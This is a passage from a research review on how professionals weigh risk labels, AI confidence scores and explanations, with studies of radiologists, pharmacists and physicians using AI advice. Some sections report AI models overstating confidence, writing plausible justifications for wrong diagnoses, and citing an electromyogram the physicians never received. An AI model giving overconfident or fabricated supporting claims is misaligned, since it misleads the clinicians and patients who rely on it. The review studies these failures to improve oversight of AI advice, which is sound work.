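Assessors' reports also reach lay people, who may interpret risk labels differently from professionals. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested several formats on 155 former jurors. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* reports that these jurors overestimated a defendant's risk when they saw a category without numbers, but their sentencing and release decisions did not differ by format. In Vitacco, Morgan and colleagues' *Does the format of the message affect what is heard?*, 103 former jurors rated risk lowest when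 the expert's testimony was numerical.

### Clinicians' preferences for percentages and colours

Clinicians disagree about which format they want. For *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* (2026), Ouaret Sorr and Ryland interviewed 15 doctors and nurses in Britain's National Health Service. OxSATS is a web-based tool that estimates the risk of suicide within six and 12 months for patients who have self-harmed, using 11 facts about each patient. Each clinician tried it on two fictional patients.

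Eleven of the 15 preferred percentages to categories. They felt that percentages reflected risk as a continuum, and some criticised labels as misleading or outdated. But they wanted clearer guidance on interpreting the percentages, and did not agree on what level of risk should lead to action. They supported training that would help each service set its own thresholds based on its patients, capacity and tolerance for risk. The psychiatrists in particular stressed that a low estimated risk of suicide did not mean a patient was in little distress or needed less help.

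After the pilot interviews, the researchers began explaining the percentages by asking clinicians to imagine 100 patients with the same risk profile, and clinicians responded well to this. But similar wording made forensic clinicians less willing to discharge Mr Jones. Clinicians may find a frequency clearer than the equivalent percentage and also react to it more strongly.

In Chiang and colleagues' study, by contrast, many GPs called the list of cancer probabilities "confronting". One GP said that telling a patient about a one-in-three risk of cancer would add 20 or 30 minutes of reassurance to the consultation. The GPs' suggestions included replacing the numbers with red, amber and green, or starting with advice on what to do, with the numbers available if needed.

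Usher-Smith and colleagues report that GPs may prefer traffic-light colours, but they base this on the same 15 interviews. A more recent review, *Pancreatic Cancer Risk Assessment Tools in Primary Care*, recommends offering both colours and numbers and quotes one of the same GPs. These reviews add little independent evidence that GPs in general prefer colours. Chiang and colleagues did not test a traffic-light display, so their study shows what GPs asked for after using numbers but not how colours would have changed their decisions.

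The GPs were also thinking about a patient who could see the screen. One said the first result should be for the patient more than the doctor, and that green would look reassuring. The OxSATS clinicians mostly discussed how to assess risk themselves, but also thought percentages would help in conversations with patients. A display could show the doctor the percentage and give the patient a simpler version.

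Interviews with 22 English GPs support using a mixture of formats. Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, found that some GPs liked simple categories for explaining risk, while most considered them vague and thought doctors should give figures to patients who asked. Most used borderline results to start a discussion. One GP would ask patients close to the threshold for heart medication whether they preferred to try changing their lifestyle first. A doctor needs to see both the number and the cut-off to know that a case is borderline.

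### Departing from a number or a category

GPs who see a numeric risk estimate often keep their original decision. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, 157 GPs made 3,140 referral decisions before and after seeing a program's estimate of the patient's cancer risk. They moved to a different point on the response scale in 26% of cases, but switched between referring and not referring in only 95 cases (3%). In Kostopoulou and colleagues' study, referral ratings stayed the same 75% of the time and risk ratings 65% of the time. These figures do not measure resistance to the advice, because the estimate often gave GPs no reason to change their minds.

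Professionals also give the same numbers different weight. *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians chose how long to treat fictional patients with blood clots. The researchers suspect that the proposed treatments differed because some clinicians used the risks the calculator gave for each patient while others followed their usual approach. Most clinicians nevertheless said the calculator had contributed to their decisions, whether or not they had changed those decisions.

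In interviews, experienced clinicians usually put their own judgment first. The more experienced GPs in Chiang and colleagues' study distrusted the program when it disagreed with them, even when the difference was large. The OxSATS clinicians said they would reconsider if an estimate was unexpectedly high, but would give priority to their own judgment if they still disagreed.

A category that comes with a prescribed action may be harder to set aside. *Risk-based stratified primary care for common musculoskeletal pain presentations* reports interviews with clinicians who used a tool that matched treatments to a patient's level of risk. One practitioner had sent some patients to physiotherapy earlier than usual because "the tool had then made me send them". A GP using the same system said, "I don't think I'm letting the template make the decision." The practitioner seems to describe losing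 ownership of the decision and the GP keeping it, but the display cannot explain this difference because both used the same format.

Legal worries could add to the pressure from a label. One GP told Moriarty and colleagues that recording a high risk of relapse and doing nothing would be worse than not using the tool. A recorded 31% might cause the same worry, but anyone reviewing the case later would first have to decide whether 31% was high.

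A category also makes the reason for dissent harder to see. A psychiatrist who discharges a "high risk" patient may think the real chance of violence is only 10%, or may accept an estimate of 31% but consider confinement too harsh at that level. If the screen shows the number and the cut-off, the psychiatrist can say whether they disagree with the estimate or the threshold. This follows from how categories work, but none of the experiments described here tested whether professionals depart more readily from a percentage than from a label or colour.

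None of them measured ownership with a questionnaire either. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland describe clinicians' emphasis on "professional ownership of assessment" as a central barrier to adopting structured tools, but this is their interpretation of the interviews. They did not compare how responsible clinicians felt after seeing a percentage versus a category. The claim that numbers preserve ownership rests on who sets the threshold. A category already has a threshold built in, and professionals may not notice this.

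## Showing how confident the model is

A percentage on the screen can describe the program rather than the patient. Suppose a program analyses a chest X-ray and estimates a 10% chance of pneumonia. If it has to answer yes or no, it will say "no pneumonia" with 90% confidence. In tests on earlier patients, its answers were right 85% of the time.

The 10% is the probability of the outcome, and the 90% is the program's confidence in this answer. A physician who mistakes the 10% for confidence will dismiss a fairly reliable answer as a guess. The 85% is the program's average accuracy. It is the same for every patient, so a physician who sees only that number can't tell a clear X-ray from a borderline one. For yes-or-no questions, confidence is lowest when the probability of the outcome is close to 50%.

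### Calibration

Confidence scores can mislead if they don't match how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated program reads ten X-rays with 80% confidence in each answer, about eight of the answers will be right. If only six are right, the program looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. But ten cases are too few to be sure, because a perfectly calibrated program would get six or fewer right in about 12% of batches of ten.

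Most programs give some answers with more confidence than others. Researchers therefore group the answers by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error. If the program gave 60% confidence on ten other X-rays and got six right, that group has no gap, and the error across all 20 is 10 percentage points:

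(10 × 20 + 10 × 0) / 20 = 10

A confidence score can be calibrated without helping a professional decide which answers to doubt. For example, a program that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the score only gives its average accuracy. The professional needs a score that is lower when the program is likely to be wrong.

Language models often overstate their confidence, and it often varies too little between cases. An image classifier calculates a probability for each possible answer, though even these probabilities can be badly calibrated. A language model states its confidence by writing a number as part of its text, and that number may not match how often the model is right. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models' stated confidence with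 how often dermatologists listed the same diagnosis. Higher confidence went with more agreement, but the models were overconfident throughout. Their confidence in their top diagnosis also barely changed from case to case, even when the dermatologists were unsure. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model working without a radiologist's support rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for every wrong answer.

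### Combining two probabilities

Suppose a physician puts the chance of pneumonia at 40% and a calibrated program puts it at 80%. The physician could average the two and get 60%. With a typical weight of advice, 0.3, the physician would end up at 52%. Combining the estimates using probability theory would give a different result, which depends on how common pneumonia is among such patients and on whether the two estimates rest on separate evidence.

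The calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The physician's odds are 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67, and the program's are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. If pneumonia was as likely as not before anyone looked at the evidence, and the two sources of evidence are independent, the physician can multiply the odds and convert the result back to a probability:

0.67 × 4 ≈ 2.67

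2.67 / (1 + 2.67) ≈ 0.73

The combined estimate is about 73%. The program's 80% is much further from 50% than the physician's 40%, so it carries more weight.

If pneumonia is rarer, both estimates already take its rarity into account, and multiplying their odds counts it twice. The physician then has to divide the result by the starting odds. If 20% of such patients have pneumonia, the starting odds are 0.25, and the combined odds become 2.67 / 0.25 ≈ 10.7, or about 91%. This is higher than either estimate because the physician's 40% is twice the usual rate, so the physician's evidence also points towards pneumonia.

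A lack of independence is harder to correct for. Independence might be a reasonable assumption if the physician relied on the patient's cough and blood tests while the program used only the X-ray. But suppose both looked at the same X-ray, noticed the same shadow and arrived at 80%. Multiplying the odds gives 94%, but the right answer is still 80%, because the calculation counts the same shadow twice.

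When two readings of one image disagree, the formula can err in either direction. The physician should adopt the program's 80% if the program detected everything the physician did and more, but should stay at 40% if the reverse is true. The physician can't tell from a confidence score which case is closer to the truth.

### How radiologists used an AI's probabilities

The most detailed evidence on how professionals do this comes from an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities for several abnormalities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

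Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 68 read the same X-rays with and without the AI, which showed how individual estimates changed. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, counting an abnormality as present if the average probability these experts gave it was above 50%.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the expert standard.

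The average effect was zero because the AI helped in some cases and did harm in others. It helped when it gave an abnormality a probability close to zero and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure without it and harmed those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula that gives separate weights to the radiologist's own estimate and to the evidence from the AI. It uses the logarithm of the odds, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying. Someone who combines independent evidence correctly gives both a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own estimate a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26. In the pneumonia example with even starting odds, the physician's log odds are −0.41 and the program's are 1.39. A physician with the radiologists'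 weights would finish at

(0.88 × −0.41) + (0.26 × 1.39) ≈ 0

which corresponds to a probability of about 50%, far below the 73% that independent evidence would justify.

Underweighting the AI wastes information, but it cannot explain why the AI did harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up better off. The harm came from the radiologists' separate error of treating the AI's probability as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray.

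Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates 40%, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, the radiologist treats it as further evidence of the abnormality and raises the estimate. But the 40% already accounts for the shadow. If the AI usually gives much higher probabilities when such a shadow is a real abnormality, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas combining the information correctly would have lowered them.

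The averages do not describe every radiologist, since 48% of them did better with the AI. The harm from uncertain predictions also may not extend to other tasks. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI raised pathologists' accuracy from 77.0% to 87.0% when the model was least confident, and from 88.0% to 95.5% when it was most confident.

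### Advice with and without a confidence display

Agarwal and colleagues compared seeing probabilities with having no AI, so their experiment does not show whether the AI's answer without probabilities would have worked better or worse. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, compared AI advice with and without probabilities among 30 US pharmacists. Each pharmacist checked whether the pills in a photograph of a filled bottle matched a reference image, 100 times without AI and 100 times with it. In the assisted checks, 15 pharmacists saw only the AI's judgement of whether the pills matched on features such as colour and shape. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the probabilities behind the AI's answer. The advice was wrong in 18 of the 100 assisted checks.

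| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | Advice only | Advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly approved the pills | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI rightly rejected the pills | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly approved the pills | – | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI wrongly rejected the pills | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists who saw the histogram followed both kinds of wrong advice less often than those who saw advice alone. They also rejected the AI's advice more often when it was right to approve, which left their overall accuracy slightly lower. The most dangerous error in a pharmacy is approving the wrong pills, but the study has little evidence on it. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is the difference between 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. Pharmacists who saw the histogram trusted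 the AI more and usually decided faster.

A confidence score offers no protection when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells, including wrong ones with low uncertainty scores. The researchers concluded that the scores alone were not enough to prevent overconfidence in the model.

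One way around this is to take the score from a source other than the model that gives the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, tested this with 72 physicians who had completed AI training. They worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric accuracy rating and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

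Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers graded the answers against an expert rubric without knowing which group each answer came from. The training alone was probably not enough, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an earlier trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors.

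The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the benchmark figure, the rating or the traffic light. The case-specific cues seem the more likely cause, because an average can't help a physician tell the three flawed recommendations from the three sound ones. But a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes could have prompted physicians to read all six more closely. Half the recommendations were wrong, so extra suspicion was also more likely to catch an error than it would be with a more reliable program.

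### How the model's confidence affects people's own

Professionals are less likely to change a judgment they are confident in. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who reassessed mammograms with AI assistance changed their rating in 23.3% of the readings where they had been least confident and 3.6% of those where they had been most confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence cut participants' odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%.

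The confidence an AI displays may in turn affect people's own confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 lay people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

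While participants worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, even though they had to state it before they saw the AI's answer. Some of the shift remained after the AI was gone. The shift occurred even among people who only watched the AI decide. When participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, the shift was smaller and had largely faded by the last stage.

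Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so their calibration got worse as their confidence moved towards the AI's. Among those who used the AI as an adviser, worse calibration was associated with more underreliance, probably because people who had become too sure of themselves kept their own wrong answers. A highly confident AI could therefore make people less willing to take its advice.

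The experiment had no control group without an AI, and every participant saw roughly the same average confidence. Some of the shift could have come from practice, or from the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move towards the middle on a second measurement. A stronger test would randomly assign people to AIs with different levels of confidence.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were surer of their decisions in cases where the AI's certainty was high. Their average ratings were about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6 when the AI's certainty was low. The cases where the AI was more certain may also have been easier.

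Studies of professionals have mostly compared work with and without AI, which doesn't isolate the effect of a confidence score. Confidence often rises more than accuracy does. Sixteen clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) became more confident with AI help but not significantly more accurate. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. Dental students and general dentists became less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, while dental radiologists could still distinguish them more clearly. In the brain tumour study, however, radiologists became more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

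None of these studies measured decision ownership. Being sure that a diagnosis is right is different from feeling that it is one's own, and a physician could be very sure of a diagnosis mainly because the program displayed a high confidence level for it.

### Confidence and the freedom to disagree

A low confidence score may make a professional feel freer to disagree. A physician who rejects an answer marked "55% confident" can cite the low score to justify the decision. A high score could discourage disagreement, because if the physician rejects an answer marked "95% confident" and the patient comes to harm, a colleague or a court can use the recorded score to criticize the decision.

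Researchers have measured the first effect, at least for reliance. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low confidence scores made participants trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer to decide. High scores had no detectable effect on trust or agreement but were associated with slightly worse performance. Cases that a model is uncertain about also tend to be harder, so the score may not be the only reason participants disagreed with the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict when they switched answers.

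The experiments described here did not test whether high confidence makes disagreeing with the model harder to defend. Agreement rates can't show this, because a physician may override a 95% answer as often as before but feel far more exposed to blame. Researchers could show professionals the same wrong advice at 60% and at 95% confidence, then ask how comfortable they would be justifying an override. They could also vary the score in a mock-juror experiment like the one on missed brain bleeds. Such a study should include physicians who follow low-confidence advice that turns out to be wrong, since that decision may also be hard to defend.

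## Explanations and the acceptance of right and wrong advice

Unlike a confidence score, an explanation gives a professional grounds for an answer that they can check. A physician who sees only "pneumonia, 90%" can trust the number or reread the whole X-ray. If the screen also shows an arrow pointing to a white patch in the left lung, the physician can look there first. Under the US rules for medical software described earlier, professionals should be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and an explanation is one way to make that possible.

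Experiments have found that explanations can make right advice easier to accept. There is much less evidence that they help people reject wrong advice, and some explanations make wrong advice more persuasive.

### What an explanation has to reveal

| Explanation | What the professional sees | What would expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Image highlight | An arrow, outline or coloured overlay on part of a scan | The marked area looks normal or has nothing to do with the diagnosis |
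| Feature list | The facts that counted for and against the answer | A fact is wrong, or an important one had no influence |
| Similar cases | Earlier cases that resemble this one, with their diagnoses | The earlier cases differ from this one in a way that matters |
| Written reasoning | An argument that leads from the findings to the answer | A finding is not in the record, or a step does not follow |
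| Cited sources | Passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports | The passage does not support the answer or concerns a different kind of patient |

An explanation can help someone catch a mistake only if checking it takes less effort than working through the case again and it looks different when the advice is wrong. An arrow pointing to a broken rib meets both conditions, because a physician can check it in seconds and a mistaken arrow points to intact bone. A coloured overlay across both lungs helps little, because the physician still has to read the lungs and the overlay might look the same for heart failure and pneumonia.

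Some explanations support the advice whether or not it is right. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation that showed users similar images, all with the label the AI had predicted. If the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the user saw pictures of melanomas.

The written explanations in that study had a similar weakness. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can analyse images, wrote them to explain predictions made by a separate image classifier. In one case the classifier labelled an irregular but benign mole as melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which was plausible because the mole did have abnormal features. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely cited signs of disease that were absent. More often they cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present, which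 a reader without medical training would find hard to dispute.

### Highlights on chest X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations that highlighted the areas of a chest X-ray an AI model had used. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

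Jabbour and colleagues found that, compared with working without AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from systematically biased models. Adding highlights to explain the biased predictions restored little of the lost accuracy.

A highlight shows which area of an image influenced a model's output, but not what finding that area supported or why. Clinicians see one X-ray at a time, and a systematic bias may become visible only across many patients. Hospital clinicians have less training in reading X-rays than radiologists, so checking the marked area may have been almost as hard for them as making the diagnosis.

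Physicians also follow wrong advice that has no explanation. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the versions of the experiment attributed it to an AI. Each participant received wrong advice on two of the X-rays. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected the wrong advice both times, and another 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected it both times, and 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Everyone received advice, so the experiment did not measure how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made without it.

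Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label made no detectable difference to either group's accuracy. Physicians' ratings of advice quality are therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow the advice.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, later tested annotations that marked where the suggested condition was visible. They analysed 222 physicians' diagnoses of six X-rays. Annotations raised accuracy by 5.7% among internal and emergency medicine physicians. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4%, which could be due to chance. The gains are close, so they are only weak evidence that non-specialists benefit more. On the hardest X-ray, the annotation seemed to help radiologists considerably as well.

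All the advice in that experiment was right, so each annotation pointed to a real abnormality. An annotation on wrong advice could be just as convincing. Gaube and colleagues suspected that some physicians in the 2021 experiment had mistaken overlapping ribs for a nodule. An arrow pointing to the overlap might have persuaded more physicians, because it does look like a nodule.

### Explained advice on job applicants

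Five hiring experiments, with 1,403 participants in total, tested both right and wrong advice. Participants read 16 two-page CVs and decided whether each applicant was suitable to become head of quality management at an automotive company. Half the applicants met the selection criteria. A control group received no advice, and everyone else saw advice that was right for 75% of the CVs.

Two of the experiments, one with 370 students and one with 242 human resources employees, compared advice attributed to an AI with advice attributed to a person. In both, the advice came without explanations. Both groups often followed wrong advice and did worse with it than people who had no advice.

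The other three experiments tested explanations, but only on students. Between a quarter and a half of them had some experience in human resources. In two of these experiments, coloured shading marked the words in the CV that had influenced the AI most. The shading did not help participants recognise wrong advice, whether they had 60 seconds per CV or as long as they liked.

In the last experiment, a bar for each selection criterion was green if the applicant fully met the criterion and red if not. The bars did not detectably improve accuracy either, although they should have made some wrong advice easy to spot, because a row of green bars contradicts the verdict "unsuitable". Participants who received wrong advice with the bars were more confident in their decisions than participants who received no advice.

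An explanation that is easy to check can still fail if people do not check it. The students knew that a mistake would not harm any real applicant or employer, so they may not have compared the bars with the verdict. A recruiter who has to defend the hire might be more careful, but the human resources employees never saw the explanations.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Language models can write out an argument in ordinary medical language, which may be easier for a physician to check than colour highlighting on an image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats of GPT-4 output in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of the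 three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | Five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
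| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis with a sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists made the most accurate decisions when the AI's diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy was 7.2 percentage points higher than when the diagnosis came with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the AI.

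The figures for wrong diagnoses support that conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, roughly as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They followed right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound. If they had been checking each step, faulty reasoning should have led some of them to reject those diagnoses.

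Part of the benefit came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step produced one more right answer in the 20 cases than asking for a diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed right diagnoses more than 90% of the time, so one extra right answer could account for as much as four or five of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for whether the AI was right. But they found no significant advantage when they included only cases where all three formats gave right answers or all three gave wrong ones. That analysis left out the cases in which the format changed the AI's answer, and it was less likely to detect an effect.

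The list of five diagnoses did worse than one might expect, given that physicians learn to consider several possibilities so that they don't settle on one too early. When the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list was wrong, most radiologists still adopted it. The correct diagnosis was lower on the list in three of those seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other possibilities. This could explain why the radiologists missed a diagnosis that was not on the list, but not why they chose the first one over a better one below it. They may have taken the order as a recommendation.

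### Planted errors in a language model's advice

A faulty written argument can contain claims that a physician could check against the patient's record. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes such a case from the trial of 44 AI-trained physicians mentioned earlier. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electromyogram (a test of electrical activity in the muscles) that the physicians had never received.

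For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited physicians in Pakistan whose training had included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of them had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

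The physicians given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice affected only the other three cases, the unadjusted 11.6-point gap in reasoning scores corresponds to a gap of about 23 points in those cases.

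The effect is large given that physicians chose whether to consult ChatGPT and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% did. Physicians could easily have confirmed that the woman's record contained no electromyogram, but only if they thought to check. The trial had no group that saw the wrong diagnoses without the supporting arguments, so it cannot show whether the invented test made the advice more persuasive.

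In the same team's later trial, described in the discussion of confidence, traffic-light warnings came from other language models, so physicians could tell that a recommendation needed a closer look without finding the flaw themselves. That may be why *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found an improvement, although the trial did not compare the lights with written explanations.

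### Citations that seem to support the answer

Citations let a professional compare the AI's answer with a source that the AI did not write. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it replies. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they believed the answer, and could then revise their own.

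Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To find out how the citations affected reliance, Chanda and colleagues looked at the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
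| CORA was wrong and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when a citation seemed to support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Physicians saw support for CORA in its citations in 121 of the 171 disputes where it was right (71%) and in 23 of the 48 where it was wrong (48%), so support was only about 1.5 times as common for right answers. CORA was right in 84% of the disputes where physicians saw support in a citation, and in 67% of those where they saw none.

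Even when no citation seemed to support its answer, CORA was right twice as often as the physician, so missing support was a reason to doubt the answer but not to reject it. The citations made the physicians more selective, but too selective given CORA's accuracy. They ended up with the right answer in 141 of the 219 disputes. They would have been right in 146 if they had adopted CORA's answer only when a citation seemed to support it, and in 171 if they had always adopted it.

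Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations, so the ratings may not have caused the decisions. A physician who found CORA's answer convincing may have read the passages more generously, despite being told to judge them separately. The numbers of wrong answers are also small. A stronger test would show physicians the same wrong answer, with a supportive passage for some and an irrelevant one for others.

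### How often the AI is wrong

An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive will raise accuracy if the AI is usually right and lower it if the AI is often wrong. Xu and colleagues' experiment with 623 lay people allows a rough estimate of how often the AI must be right for accuracy to rise. Participants judged whether 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, first alone or with the AI's help. For each participant, the AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. The table gives the change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points.

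| | Advice and confidence only | Image highlights | Similar images | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |

Written reasoning produced the largest gain from right advice and the largest loss from wrong advice. The loss was significantly larger than with advice alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raised the concern that fluent language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves. These results are consistent with that concern, at least for lay people.

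Let *r* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The average change in accuracy is then

13.4*r* − 21.1(1 − *r*) with written reasoning

8.6*r* − 14.6(1 − *r*) with advice alone

At the experiment's 83% accuracy, these formulas give gains of about 7.6 points for written reasoning and 4.7 for advice alone, close to the 7.7 and 4.8 that Xu and colleagues report. The two have the same effect when the AI is right about 58% of the time, and written reasoning does better above that. If the AI is right only half the time, the formulas give losses of 3.9 points for written reasoning and 3.0 for advice alone. People would probably grow suspicious of an AI that was wrong so often, so the formulas indicate the direction of the effect but don't forecast its size.

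This helps explain why the experiments seem to contradict one another. Gaube and colleagues' annotated advice was always right, so their experiment could only show the benefit of persuasion. The planted-error trial gave one group wrong advice in half its cases, and persuasion does the most harm when the advice is wrong. Comparing the two therefore gives little evidence about whether annotations are better than written arguments.

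### Experienced physicians and less expert users

Expertise should make an explanation easier to check. A dermatologist can tell at a glance whether an "irregular border" is really irregular, while a lay person may see the irregularity only because the text mentions it. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu says less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as evidence for the answer. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

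Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had six years' experience on average. The physicians' task was much harder, because they had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Advice alone helped them most and written reasoning least, the reverse of the order among lay people, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about two percentage points at most, whatever explanation came with it.

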